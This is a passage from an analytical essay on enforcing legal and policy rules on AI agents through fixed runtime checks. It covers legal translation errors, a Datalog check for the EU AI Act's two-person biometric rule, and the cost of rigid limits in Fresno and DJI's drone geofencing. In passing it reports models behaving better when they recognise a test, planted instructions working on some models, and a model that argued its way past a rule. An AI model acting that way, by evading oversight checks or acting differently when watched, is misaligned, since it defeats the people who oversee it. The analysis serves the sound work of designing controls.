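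The simulation then made the check unreliable. When the check missed 1% of violations and the enforcement software failed 1% of the time, about 0.5 large orders per run got through. When those rates rose to 10% and 5%, 3.7 got through. That is close to the 3.9 expected if the two kinds of failure were independent, since together they would let through 14.5% of the 26.8 orders.

Besanson concludes that the remaining violations depend on errors in the enforcement layer rather than on how often the agent has an opportunity to break the rule. This is slightly overstated, because twice as many large orders would, by the same multiplication, produce about twice as many violations. The practical point still holds, since engineers can test and repair a check, while a company can rarely reduce the number of large orders without doing less business.

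Human review took considerable time even in this simple setting. SARC sent about 160 of every 1,000 orders to a person, mostly because they involved a new supplier. The simulation assumed six minutes per case, which comes to 16 hours of work per 1,000 orders.

### The rules and risks outside the tests

All these experiments depend on rules that are precise enough to score, and many real rules aren't. Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files of 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 rules for AI agents. About 17% covered reasoning, communication or style, such as explaining a change before making it, and another 38% covered the contents of files. Only the remaining 45% covered operations that ActPlane could check, and all 38 rules in its main test came from that group. Shang and colleagues likewise used only violations that a single tool call could reveal. The success rates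 for fixed checks therefore apply to the rules best suited to such checks.

Programming rules are also an easier case than a standard such as treating job applicants fairly, because programming consists largely of commands with fixed names.

The figures for instructions may also be too favourable because models sometimes recognise a test and may behave better when they do. An instructed agent could therefore break more rules in ordinary work than the 14.8% that Shang and colleagues measured. A fixed check gives the same result whether or not the model recognises the test, although a determined attacker might find a way around it that the benchmark didn't cover.

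Most of these scores also weight all violations equally and all blocked tasks equally. If the limit is $500, a $501 transfer counts as much as a $5 million one, and a blocked newsletter counts as much as a blocked medical appointment. A barrier that reduces the number of violations could still let through the most harmful ones, and a small drop in completed tasks could mainly affect people who urgently needed those tasks done.

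## Turning a legal duty into an executable check

All these experiments started from rules that software could apply, but statutes are rarely written that way. Somebody first has to read the statute and decide what obligation it creates, for whom and when. Somebody then has to restate that obligation as a formal constraint, a condition that is either true or false for a given set of recorded facts. Finally, an engineer has to turn the constraint into a runtime check by connecting it to live data at a point where it can stop an action.

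SARC, the design for agents in regulated businesses, requires its users to write these decisions down. For each constraint, they must state its legal source, its class (such as an absolute prohibition or a case for human decision), the condition to test, the point at which the software tests it, and the response to a violation. An auditor can then trace a blocked payment back to a clause in a statute. But the framework does not resolve whether the specification matches a regulator's reading of the law, which Besanson treats as an institutional question. Turning a legal duty into a check therefore starts with interpreting the law, even when a programmer does so without noticing.

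Turning even a speed limit into an executable check can go wrong in three ways. The law may be ambiguous, because "50 km/h" leaves open whether ten minutes above the limit is one offence or several. The programmer may translate it incorrectly, for example by comparing a speed in miles per hour with a limit in kilometres per hour. The system may also lack a relevant fact, such as who was driving. Testing can expose the unit error, but a legislature or court must decide how to count offences, and identifying the driver requires better evidence.

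### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

For their 2013 paper *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the programmers worked separately, and each wrote a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets. They all used the same data, which a sensor in a car had recorded during an hour-long commute. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) adds that the programmers were third-year computer science students who had two weeks and were also given a list of the speed limits along the route.

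The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law" and another to implement the law's intent. They gave the third group a spoken briefing and a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked for accuracy.

The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. If a sensor takes one reading a second, a program that tickets every reading above the limit would issue 600 tickets for ten minutes of speeding. Programmers had to decide whether consecutive readings were one offence, whether a longer offence was more serious, and whether to tolerate slight speeding. On hilly stretches, the car exceeded the limit even with its cruise control set exactly at the limit.

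Much of this spread came from gaps in the law rather than programming mistakes. The speeds and limits were exact numbers, but the law did not cover continuous measurement, and people often write laws assuming lenient enforcement, as Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) point out in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers later asked the programmers if they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no, except one who would agree if she could build in an exception for herself.

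The researchers warned governments against leaving such coding to contractors, because details that seem minor need a decision from someone with the authority to make rules. They recommended that a legislature or enforcement agency write the specification and test the software rigorously. Someone would still have to interpret the law, but it would be a body accountable for the result.

### Adding a legal expert

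The students in that experiment had no legal training. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tested whether adding legal expertise would help. Of its 15 teams, nine contained only computer scientists and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Each team had up to five hours to turn part of US bankruptcy law into a website that would tell debtors whether that part applied to them.

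The provision lists debts that survive bankruptcy, such as child support. Some student debts survive too, unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Courts disagree about what this phrase means. Most federal appeals courts require the debtor to prove three things, including good-faith efforts to repay, while two courts consider all the circumstances. But courts agree on the structure of the provision, since they all consider each debt separately.

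Most of the finished tools gave incorrect advice and applied standards that were too harsh, even when a law student had helped, and the teams did not notice the errors. Several teams misread the undisputed part and concluded that a fraudster could escape a debt by taking out a student loan. One pair said this didn't seem right but thought they had read the text correctly. Another participant looked up "dependents" and found material on tax law, which defines the word differently from bankruptcy law.

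The mistakes about fraud and dependents were faulty translations, because the teams missed an answer that was in the law. They also worked quickly and had little experience. Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to well-funded companies that have refined their products for decades, such as the makers of tax software.

Tax law is also easier to translate. The facts are mostly numbers already in digital form, and much of the reasoning is arithmetic. Grimmelmann's *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a programming language that restates the French tax code section by section and clause by clause, so the program is easier to compare with the statute. Even tax software involves interpretation, though. At the conference where Shay and colleagues presented their experiment, the law professor Harry Surden noted that TurboTax contains many judgement calls that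 the US tax authority has accepted more or less without question.

### Translations that ran but were wrong

Language models could greatly reduce the work of translating law into formal rules. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) reports a small test of this with the version of GPT-4 available in January 2024. The target formal system represents each legal rule as a pair, with conditions as the input and a legal conclusion as the output. Some rules impose duties or grant permissions, and others define the terms those rules use, such as "adult" or "employee".

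Definitions are a large part of the work. Researchers have used this formal system to encode provisions of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in a collection called DAPRECO. According to Wiles, it holds 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 definitional rules, so definitions make up nearly two-thirds of it.

Wiles gave GPT-4 four English sentences, ran the code it produced and asked for corrections until the code seemed right. Three of the four accepted translations were wrong:

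| Rule in English | What the accepted code did |
|---|---|
| Anyone who is blond or is not wearing a tie must leave the room | Ordered everyone to leave |
| Every man must run | Worked, but treated anyone named in the rule as a man without checking |
| If a manager has a duty to do something, his secretary must write it in his agenda | Never checked whether the person was a manager |
| A satellite must stay more than 200 km from the International Space Station | Measured distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude |

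The code for the first rule came with four test cases, and in three of them the person had to leave. The fourth was Alice, who wore a tie and was not blond, and the code wrongly required her to leave. For the rule about managers, GPT-4 had written beside one test that Dave was not a manager and so his secretary should have no duty, but the code gave her one anyway. Wiles noticed all three errors only while preparing the paper.

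The test covered four sentences in a single session with a model that is now old, so it can't be used to estimate how often current models make such mistakes. It does show what the mistakes look like. When GPT-4 used a function that did not exist, the program failed and the problem was obvious. But the three wrong translations ran normally and looked plausible. The mistranslated rules in Zheng and colleagues' ActPlane test were hard to notice for the same reason.

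### Coverage and faithfulness

Palumbo and colleagues recommend two checks before a company enforces a translated policy with FORGE, their reference monitor. The first, coverage, checks that every relevant requirement in the original text has at least one formal rule. The second, faithfulness, checks that every formal rule has a basis in the requirement it is supposed to express.

In FORGE's own airline experiment, the written policy required agents to make only one tool call at a time, but the formal policy had no rule for this. Agents made several calls at once in about a third of the turns in which they used tools, with or without FORGE. The benchmark didn't penalise this, so its scores could not have revealed the missing rule.

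A benefits system in Colorado had the opposite fault. Escher and colleagues recount that its food assistance application included a question about whether applicants were "beggars", although the word appeared in neither the law nor the official guidance. Checking each question against its legal source should have revealed that this one had none.

Both checks compare one text with another, so they can miss a fault in how the code runs. GPT-4's translation of the rule about ties had a counterpart for each part of the English sentence, and a reviewer could easily have passed it. The error appeared only when the code ran on the case of someone who should have been allowed to stay. A translated law therefore also needs test cases with different correct answers, written by someone who has worked out the answers independently of the code.

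The checks also cannot resolve an ambiguity. To assess coverage, a reviewer needs a list of what the law requires, and drawing up that list involves interpreting the law. Palumbo and colleagues accept that a policy may fail validation because the original text is unclear. The policy's author then has to choose a meaning before the software can enforce the policy.

### Two people must confirm a match

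Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, and its fifth paragraph is specific enough to turn into an executable check. It concerns remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. The official wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires safeguards to ensure that the deployer takes no action or decision based on an identification until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

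The requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, according to the text on activeMind.legal. An amendment to the Act has postponed the duties for this category of system to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

Suppose a football stadium uses such a system to spot banned supporters, in a country that permits this, and an AI agent can cancel their tickets. Before anyone writes code, a lawyer has to decide whether a guard walking over to look more closely is already an "action", whether "separately" means that the second reviewer must not see the first one's answer, and whether the person operating the system can be one of the two. On the last point, the Act's preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allows the operator to be one of them and lets the two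 come from the same organisation or different ones.

Suppose the lawyer decides that cancelling a ticket is an action and that two confirmations from different people are enough. In Datalog, the language FORGE uses, the check takes two lines:

```
Confirmed(m) :- Confirms(p, m), Confirms(q, m), p != q.
Deny(a) :- ReliesOn(a, m), Match(m), not Confirmed(m).
```

Here *m* is a match, *p* and *q* are people, and *a* is an action. The first line treats a match as confirmed if two different people have confirmed it. The second blocks any action that relies on an unconfirmed match.

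Suppose the system matches a visitor to a banned supporter and records this as match 17. A reviewer named Ana confirms it, and the agent tries to cancel the visitor's ticket. The software finds only one confirmation and refuses. Confirming again as Ana changes nothing, because *p* and *q* must be different people. Once her colleague Ben also confirms match 17, the rule no longer blocks the cancellation. If Ben mistakenly confirms match 18 instead, the visitor's ticket stays valid.

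This last protection depends on the rule tying each confirmation to a particular match, a detail a translator can easily leave out. Palumbo and colleagues' airline policy accepts a customer's confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation without tying it to a particular reservation, so consent to one change could count as consent to another. A biometric check written the same way might let two confirmations of one face authorise action against someone else.

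### What the two lines miss

The check reliably captures two recorded confirmations of the same match, but Article 14(5) requires more than that.

| Requirement | What software can record | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| No action or decision before confirmation | Attempts to cancel a ticket through the system | A guard who sees the match on a screen and turns the visitor away |
| At least two people | Confirmations from two accounts | One person using both accounts |
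| Separate verification | The time of each confirmation, and whether the first answer was visible | A conversation between the reviewers |
| Real verification | How long each reviewer had the images open | Whether the reviewer compared the faces |
| Competence and training | Certificates and completed courses | Whether the reviewer can distinguish similar faces |
| Authority | Job titles and permissions | Whether a manager discourages staff from rejecting matches |
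| The exception | The system's declared purpose | Whether the law considers the requirement disproportionate |

Better engineering can close some of these gaps. The software could hide Ana's answer until Ben has given his, and accept confirmations only from people on a list of trained staff. Authority is harder to record. *EU AI Act Human Oversight*, an unofficial commentary, argues that overseers lack real authority if a manager reviews every override as an exception. A staff database would still list those overseers as authorised.

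The exception needs a fourth condition in the second line, `not Exempt(a)`, which depends on two facts. The system's purpose must be on the statutory list, and the two-person requirement must be deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. A programmer who encoded only the purpose would exempt every police force in the EU, including those in countries where no law deems the requirement disproportionate. Software can apply the second fact once a lawyer has entered it, but can't derive it from the camera data. The exception doesn't cover the stadium in any case, because the stadium is a private business enforcing its own bans.

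As with FORGE's other policies, the effect of a missing record depends on which one is missing. The software blocks a lawful cancellation if it has no record of Ben's confirmation, but allows the cancellation without confirmation if it has no record that the agent relied on match 17.

Attention may be the hardest requirement to verify. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites research showing that the more people trust an automated system, the less likely they are to notice when it fails. People come to trust an accurate system, so its rare mistakes may be especially hard to catch. A second reviewer helps less if both make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer accepts one false match in five. If their errors are independent, both will accept about one in 25. If the same blurred images mislead both of them, the figure could be close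 to one in five, but the log would contain two confirmations in either case.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to resource-intensive measurements of whether oversight works. The two lines of Datalog amount to an automatic checklist. To measure effectiveness, the stadium could mix known false matches into the reviewers' work and count how many both reviewers accept. It could then remove those who do poorly from the list of approved reviewers. This would turn part of "competence" into a fact the software can use, although reviewers might do worse at the end of a long shift than in the test.

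### Reasonable care and the model as judge

Article 14(5) at least gives a programmer a number of people, an act of confirmation and a particular identification to work with. A duty to take reasonable care gives them nothing comparable, because what it requires depends on more circumstances than a drafter can list in advance. When stadium staff remove someone, for example, reasonable care depends partly on how crowded the exit is and whether the person is ill or has a child with them.

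The stadium could adopt narrower rules, such as a ban on sending an unaccompanied child out at night. Software could enforce these rules if it had the facts, but staff could obey them all and still act carelessly. Wiles argues that words such as "reasonable" and "good faith" are deliberately hard to formalise, to leave room for context and changing social norms. More precise code would not solve this, because it would replace the legal standard with a company's own rules.

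One option is to let a language model judge the vague part. FORGE allows this, and Palumbo and colleagues demonstrate it with a set of personal assistants built on OpenClaw. In their example, a manager's assistant asks Alex's private assistant when Alex is free. The private assistant drafts a reply that mentions doctor's appointments, dinner with his parents and stress about a failed client pitch. The policy forbids giving reasons for his absence, and a language model checks the draft against it. The software blocks the message and sends back an explanation, and the assistant's second draft gives only the available times.

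The model does this job better than any list of forbidden words could, because people can describe a medical appointment in countless ways. But the model can be wrong, even though the rest of the check is fixed. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that if the model misses a cleverly worded reference to a doctor's appointment, private information gets out. They consider its error rate against deliberate deception an open problem.

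An engineer could at least keep the model's uncertainty visible. FORGE currently reduces each verdict to yes or no. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) instead assigns probabilities to the recorded facts and carries them through the policy's rules. Suppose a policy forbids sending confidential text to outsiders, and the software estimates a 90% chance that a text is confidential and an 80% chance that its recipient is an outsider. If the two are independent, the chance of a violation is 72%. If they may be related, it could be anywhere from 70% to 80%. Somebody still has to decide what probability is high enough to block the message, because a duty of reasonable care doesn't specify one. The calculation also helps only if the original estimates are sound, and a model can assign a high probability to something false.

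The harm a wrong verdict does depends on what the rest of the policy lets it change. The stadium could require Ana and Ben each to write a sentence explaining why the faces match, and have a model block the cancellation if either explanation looks careless. In FORGE a denial overrides a permission, so the model could add a reason to refuse but not remove the need for two confirmations. Its mistakes would cause delays or let through a careless review that the two-line check would have missed anyway. Letting a model decide whether the statutory exception applies would be much riskier, because one wrong answer could remove the two-person requirement.

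## What is lost when a limit allows no exceptions

The stadium's two-line check blocks any ticket cancellation based on a camera match until a second person has confirmed the match. It does so even if Ben has gone home ill and the visitor is carrying a flare. This does little harm, because a guard who has seen the flare can turn the visitor away without relying on the camera. With other rigid limits, nobody can make an exception. Most of the evidence on the harm this does comes from limits on people, such as traffic fines, watering rules and drone controls, and only partly applies to AI agents.

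### Laws written with leniency in mind

Hartzog and colleagues argue that law enforcement should stay partly inefficient. Police officers and courts work slowly, so they have always punished far fewer offences than people commit, and each officer has a personal threshold for when speeding deserves a ticket. Automation removes this inefficiency, and with it the leniency that legislators assumed when they wrote most existing laws. In the speeding experiment, a typical driver could have received more than 500 tickets for an hour's commute, on a route that never had more than two police cars and often had none.

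Hartzog and colleagues also argue that programmers cannot fully foresee the circumstances in which people will break a rule. The law excuses many offences if they were necessary to prevent a worse harm, as when a driver speeds to get someone to hospital, but a sensor that measures only speed cannot detect the emergency. They add that societies need some room for disobedience, because campaigners such as Martin Luther King Jr. broke laws for good moral reasons. They therefore also distrust devices that make an offence impossible, such as a car that will not start for a drunk driver.

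They conclude that a government that automates one stage of enforcement should deliberately keep human involvement and delay in another. In Modesto, California, a police officer spends a few hours a day checking about 40 suspected red-light offences recorded by cameras, and rejects about a fifth of them. Iowa City went further and banned automatic traffic enforcement unless an officer witnesses the offence and issues the ticket on the spot.

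But leniency often depends on who is asking for it. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh, who argues that stereotyping by police officers is especially dangerous because of their authority. Joh also points out that officers often use a traffic offence as a pretext to stop a driver and look for evidence of something else. If cameras issued all the tickets, officers would lose that pretext.

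This objection weakens the case for inefficiency more than the case for human judgement. If a speed limit is too strict to enforce fully, a legislature can raise it or define a tolerance that applies to everyone, which is fairer than depending on where the patrol cars are. But no legislature can list every emergency, so there is still a good reason to have someone who can listen to an excuse. That person's decisions need to be recorded so that others can check who benefits from them.

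Leniency may benefit the people an AI agent acts for, though the agent itself has nothing to gain from it. A clerk might accept a form that arrives three minutes late because the applicant's train broke down, while a fixed check on an agent that processes forms would reject it. However, lawmakers could tolerate some rule-breaking partly because one person can break a rule only so often. An agent could book tables at fifty restaurants every evening and cancel all but one. At that scale, strict enforcement may be closer to what lawmakers wanted than leniency would be.

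### Automatic fines in Fresno

In *On Software Regulation*, Wagner (2004) warned that relying too heavily on software would make regulation more extreme and less stable. Enforcing a rule once more takes almost no extra resources, and software lacks "safety valves", such as a third party who can soften a harsh arrangement. An experiment in Fresno, California, later showed how unstable such regulation can be.

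Fresno restricts outdoor watering in summer to three nights a week. Its five part-time inspectors caught about 0.4% of violations, and 68% of households broke the rules at least once in the summer of 2016. The city also had smart meters in every single-family home. Browne, Gazze and colleagues (2023), in *Man vs. Machine*, worked with the city to test whether the meters could do the inspectors' job.

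From July to September 2018, the researchers randomly divided nearly 89,000 households into twelve groups. In nine groups the meters detected violations automatically, and in three the city continued to rely on inspectors. Meter readings don't show whether water went to a sprinkler or a shower, so the city treated very high use during banned hours as outdoor watering. The researchers set this threshold at 300, 500 or 700 gallons an hour, and they also varied the fines. On the standard scale, a household received a warning in the first month with a violation, then a $50 fine and then a $100 fine. Other groups faced fines of half or a quarter of those amounts.

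The automatic system worked as intended. The city fined 14.3% of households in the automated groups, compared with 0.1% under inspection. Violations fell by 17%, from 3.7 to 3.1 per household each month, and summer water use fell by 2.9%. Some of the saving lasted into autumn, after the restrictions had ended.

Complaints and disputes rose by 1,102%. The percentage is so large partly because few people had complained before. Automation led to 1,747 extra calls to the city over three months, or roughly one for every 23 households in the automated groups. The calls led the city to suspend penalties for twelve days in August while staff worked through the backlog. The day after the pilot ended, the city stopped issuing fines altogether. In April 2019 its council voted unanimously to halve the maximum penalty, allow more hours of watering, raise the threshold to 400 gallons and prohibit fines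 based on meter readings.

Cutting the fines to a quarter barely changed the number of calls, which suggests that the amount was not people's main objection. Raising the threshold reduced the calls but also saved less water. The city could therefore have made the system more acceptable by building in some tolerance and accepting smaller water savings.

Fresno may have been an unusually hard place to try this. Residents had fought water meters for years, including in court, and some callers objected to the random assignment of thresholds and fines, which a permanent scheme would not have. Wealthier households and the heaviest water users also accounted for a disproportionate share of the increase in calls. The number of complaints is therefore a better measure of political pressure than of how many people the city had treated unfairly.

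The meters led to fines afterwards but did not stop anyone from watering a lawn. A valve that shut off the sprinklers would be closer to a hard constraint, and residents might have resented it more or less than a fine. When a check blocks an AI agent, the user is left with an unfinished task instead of a bill, which can be just as irritating. Fresno's residents needed a council vote to get rid of automatic fines, but many users can change their agent's settings themselves and may be able to switch off a check in a minute.

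### Drones that would not take off

Geofencing software uses a drone's location to keep it out of mapped areas. DJI, a Chinese company and the world's largest drone maker, introduced it voluntarily in 2013 to protect places such as airports, prisons and government buildings. Fortune (2015) reported that a US bill to require geofencing in every drone had stalled. After drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport in 2018, people again proposed software to keep drones away from airfields. Lucy writes in *Law School 2061* that Roger Brownsword uses this case to illustrate "technological management", his term for regulation that sets what people can do instead of what they ought to do.

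On 13 January 2025, DJI stopped blocking flights in these zones in the United States. DJI (2025) announced that its apps would instead show "Enhanced Warning Zones", based on maps from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and that pilots would decide whether to fly. It had begun the same change in Europe a year earlier. *Regulation by design* (Prifti, Morley and colleagues, 2024) would call this a move from "hardcoding", which makes no allowance for context, to "softcoding", which leaves users more choice.

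The old system allowed exceptions, but they took time. Even after a pilot got instant approval from an FAA system to fly near an airport, they had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to unlock the drone. DJI said these delays were most serious for public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. For example, a rescue team searching for a missing child beside a runway could have the aviation authority's permission and still be unable to take off until a DJI employee unlocked its drone.

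DJI also described the system as an educational tool, never meant for enforcement. This is hard to accept, because the software had stopped people from flying. The company's complaint about delays is more convincing, but it does not show that DJI had to remove the block. AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports* reports that an earlier study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University had recommended connecting manufacturers' geofences to the FAA's approval system. A drone could then unlock as soon as the FAA approved the flight, and stay locked otherwise.

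The same study found that geofencing did little to deter unauthorised flights unless it imposed strict restrictions. This suggests that replacing a block with a warning removes most of the protection. However, AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that the sample was small and might not be representative.

Nobody has clearly measured the effect of the 2025 change. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) mentions that an unauthorised DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft at about the same time, but one accident cannot establish a trend. *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (Wallace, Rice and colleagues, 2025) studied drone flights across the country. According to *Flying*, it found that many pilots flew too high or without authorisation, and that the removal of geofencing made the problem worse. But the report came out only two months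 after the US change, so it can hardly have captured the results.

Governments have since concentrated on other controls. Akin (2026) reports that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has added all foreign-made drones to its Covered List, which names equipment it considers a security risk. Popa (2026), in *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*, reports that in August 2026 the FCC proposed banning DJI drones with thermal cameras, laser scanners or spraying systems, including models it had already approved. The European Commission plans new rules to improve the identification and registration of civilian drones. These measures concern who makes and owns a drone, and would not by themselves stop anyone from flying it over a runway.

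### When the agent is the only channel

The rescue team could not get around the block because the locked drone was its only one. For AI agents, too, how much a refusal matters depends on whether anyone can still do the task another way. If view-only access stops an assistant from deleting an email, the owner can delete it by hand in a few seconds.

Suppose a city closes its housing office's counter and phone line and has an AI agent handle all requests for emergency accommodation. A fixed check prevents the agent from booking a room for anyone who has not uploaded proof of identity. One night a woman asks for help after fleeing her home without her papers. A clerk could have called the police or a shelter to confirm her story, or booked the room and sorted out the documents in the morning. Even if the agent interprets her situation correctly, it cannot make the booking.

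Both checks work in the same way, but the service around the agent differs. A city can make a rigid limit much less harmful, without loosening it, by keeping a person on duty who has the authority to book a room. But organisations often introduce agents to save on staff, so they may remove the person and the counter when they add the check.

The urgency of a request also matters. An unanswered request to delete a newsletter can wait a week, but the woman needs a room that night. An office that reviews refused requests every Monday offers her no real alternative, even though it has human review.

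### When the law changes and the code does not

The airport zones on DJI's old maps also did not always match the FAA's boundaries, because the company had drawn them from an international standard. A drone could therefore block a legal flight or allow an illegal one. The 2025 correction reached a drone only when its owner connected the app to the internet and accepted the update.

Legal limits can also disappear quickly. In 2026 the FAA withdrew a nationwide restriction on flying drones near federal immigration enforcement operations after a photojournalist sued. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, whose lawyers brought the case, describes it in *Journalist's lawsuit prompts FAA to abandon no fly zone near DHS vehicles*. Pilots were free to fly once the restriction was gone. If manufacturers had built the restriction into their drones, lawful filming would have remained impossible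 until each manufacturer sent out an update and each owner installed it.

Hartzog and colleagues warn that automated systems become entrenched and hard to modify once a government has adopted them. Entrenchment isn't inevitable, since a company can change a line of code in an afternoon, while a legislature may take years to amend a statute. But someone has to notice that the law has changed and be responsible for changing the code. A police officer who hears that a court has struck down a rule can stop applying it the same day, whereas a fixed check keeps applying it until someone updates it, and the people it blocks may not know that the rule no longer exists.

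Limits on AI agents can also become outdated as the agents change. Without CaMeL's protection, planted instructions often worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but never on GPT-5.5. A company that required approval for every outgoing email because of the weaker model may be wasting its employees' time after it switches to the stronger one. A more capable agent may also find a way around a barrier that was adequate for its predecessor.

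A fixed check can become outdated, but that is not a reason to rely on training instead. When a law changes, a developer that trained a model to follow it has to retrain the model and then test whether the old behaviour is gone. A written instruction is the easiest to update, and a fixed check is not much harder if the company knows where it is.

### Ways to let exceptions back in

A recorded override lets a person bypass a block by giving a reason, which the software stores with their name and the time. For the woman without papers, a night manager could enter "identity confirmed by shelter" and book the room. The record also helps improve the rule. If half of all overrides are made for the same reason, the rule probably needs an exception for it.

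Overriding a limit could become a habit, as approving commands did for Anthropic's paid testers. Requiring a reason may slow people down at first, but they can soon learn to type "urgent" every time.

The agent must also be unable to use the override itself. A model that can argue its way past a rule, as Mythos 5 did, could easily fill in a box asking for a justification, so the override has to require something the agent does not have, such as a code sent to the manager's own phone. Otherwise, the limit is no longer a hard constraint, and the company is again relying on the model's judgement.

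Escalation passes the case to someone with the authority to decide, so the person who wants the exception does not also grant it. Modesto's officer reviews suspected traffic offences in this way, and if the officer's rejections are correct, about eight drivers a day avoid an undeserved ticket. But DJI's unlocking service, also a form of escalation, took too long for the people who needed it most. The law professor Danielle Citron, whom Hartzog and colleagues cite, has pointed out that reviewers may also follow the software's recommendation even when they suspect a malfunction.

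Human review can also bring back the unequal treatment that automation was supposed to remove. A reviewer may be more sympathetic to some applicants than to others, and some people are more likely to ask for an exception. In Fresno the wealthy complained more often, so an office that grants exceptions mainly to those who complain could help the people who need it least. Regularly comparing who asks, who succeeds and how long they wait would at least show whether this is happening. A reviewer's power to make exceptions is also different from a right to challenge the limit itself.

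A temporary limit expires on a fixed date unless someone renews it, so an obsolete rule doesn't stay in force just because everyone forgot about it. But people may not adapt to a limit they expect to disappear. Browne and colleagues suspect that some Fresno households did not buy sprinkler timers or replace their lawns because the pilot was due to last only three months. A company might likewise put off redesigning its agent if it expects a restriction to lapse before the work is finished.

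Someone also has to decide what happens if the renewal is late. If a ban on large transfers expires, an agent could empty an account because the employee responsible for renewing the ban was on holiday. If the ban stays in force until somebody reviews it, it may outlive its purpose. Letting the ban expire is worse where the agent could do something irreversible, while keeping it is worse where people depend on the agent for something urgent.

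Scheduled review keeps the limit in force, but someone must regularly compare it with current law and the record of refusals and overrides. This takes staff time, and a rule can still become outdated the day after a review. The evidence is also lopsided, because people the limit wrongly blocks may complain, while those it protects usually never find out. Fresno's council heard from angry residents, but detecting the water saved took a randomised experiment with tens of thousands of households. A company reviewing a limit on its agent can gather some of the missing evidence by replaying a sample of blocked tool calls in an isolated copy of its system and recording their effects.

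## Contestability, moral freedom and the power to set limits

Even with overrides, escalation and scheduled reviews, the company that runs the limit decides whether to grant an exception and whether its own rule was sound. A person it blocks may want someone independent to decide whether the company was entitled to impose the limit at all. Some legal theorists object even to limits that never block anyone by mistake, because these limits take away decisions that people ought to make for themselves.

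### From "ought" to "can"

Roger Brownsword's objection starts from the difference between telling people what they ought to do and controlling what they can do. *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (Brownsword, 2019) describes a regulator that builds its view of how people should behave into a product or a place, instead of expressing it as a rule. People then find only that some actions are possible and others are not. In an example he takes from Mireille Hildebrandt, a smart home could show its residents how much electricity they are using and leave the decision to them, or it could block the washing machine for the rest of the day once they pass a threshold.

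In *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*, Brownsword argues that technological management might deprive people of a way to express their dignity. People express it when they freely do what they judge to be right, for the right reason, and they can do this only if they could also have done wrong. When technology removes the wrong option, a person who complies has not chosen to. People also need choices between right and wrong to develop moral judgement, so a society that removes too many of them could end up with well-behaved members who have no morality of their own.

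If an AI agent is a tool, as is usually assumed, it has no moral choice to lose, but its user might. Suppose an accountant asks an agent to move a client's money into his own account, and a fixed check blocks the transfer. The premises about dignity and choice apply to him as they do to anyone. But the check removed less of his choice than the argument implies, because he had already chosen to steal when he made the request, and the check only prevented the result.

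Brownsword describes two views of such cases. "Unrestricted moralists" want people to do right by choice in everything, even where rules fail and a technical barrier would work. "Restricted moralists" accept barriers that protect the basic conditions everyone needs to live and make choices. The core of criminal law arguably secures these same conditions. Brownsword leaves the dispute open. The restricted view seems more persuasive here, because the client should not have to risk her savings so that her accountant can be honest by choice.

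The premise about moral development depends on how many choices technology removes. Brownsword points out that people have fitted locks to their doors for centuries without destroying moral life, and that enough occasions for choosing well may remain. His answer to this objection is that a state's concerted use of technology is different from scattered private locks. But he accepts that it is hard to know whether any particular use matters unless someone can identify the point at which technology starts to crowd out moral reasoning.

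Brownsword's argument applies more directly to AI agents when he discusses Diana, a sales representative imagined by Hildebrandt, whose digital assistant organises her life through her phone, house and car. He asks what would happen if Diana began to let it resolve her moral dilemmas. She still makes the judgement if she consults it as a "critical friend", but if she habitually defers to it, she may stop making moral judgements at all.

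This worry applies more to trained judgement than to fixed checks. A customer whose payment the software has blocked can still think the bank is wrong, but she has less reason to work out moral questions herself if an agent gives her good advice nearly every time. Moving limits from the surrounding software into the model's training would therefore not avoid Brownsword's objection, and might strengthen it.

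He also discusses a thought experiment in which the philosopher Shannon Vallor imagines an ancient Athens whose laws worked so unobtrusively that its citizens almost never did wrong, yet could not explain why their conduct was good. Her example involves laws rather than software, and the harm arises because nobody notices them. A refusal that the user can see and argue with is therefore less harmful in this respect than an option that is removed without the user knowing.

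### The rule of law when nobody can break the rule

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that rules should, among other things, be public, intelligible, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and that officials should act in line with the rules they have declared. In *Technological management and the rule of law*, Brownsword (2016) asks whether the spirit of these principles can apply to technical barriers and whether they could serve as a test for abuse of regulatory power.

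Some of these requirements transfer easily to rules enforced by software. People can always obey a ban that nobody can break, for example. But publicity matters more than usual, because a user cannot look up a rule that exists only in a company's software. The match between declared rules and official action also matters more. If a company's published policy allows a payment but its software blocks it, the customer cannot pay despite having followed the declared rule.

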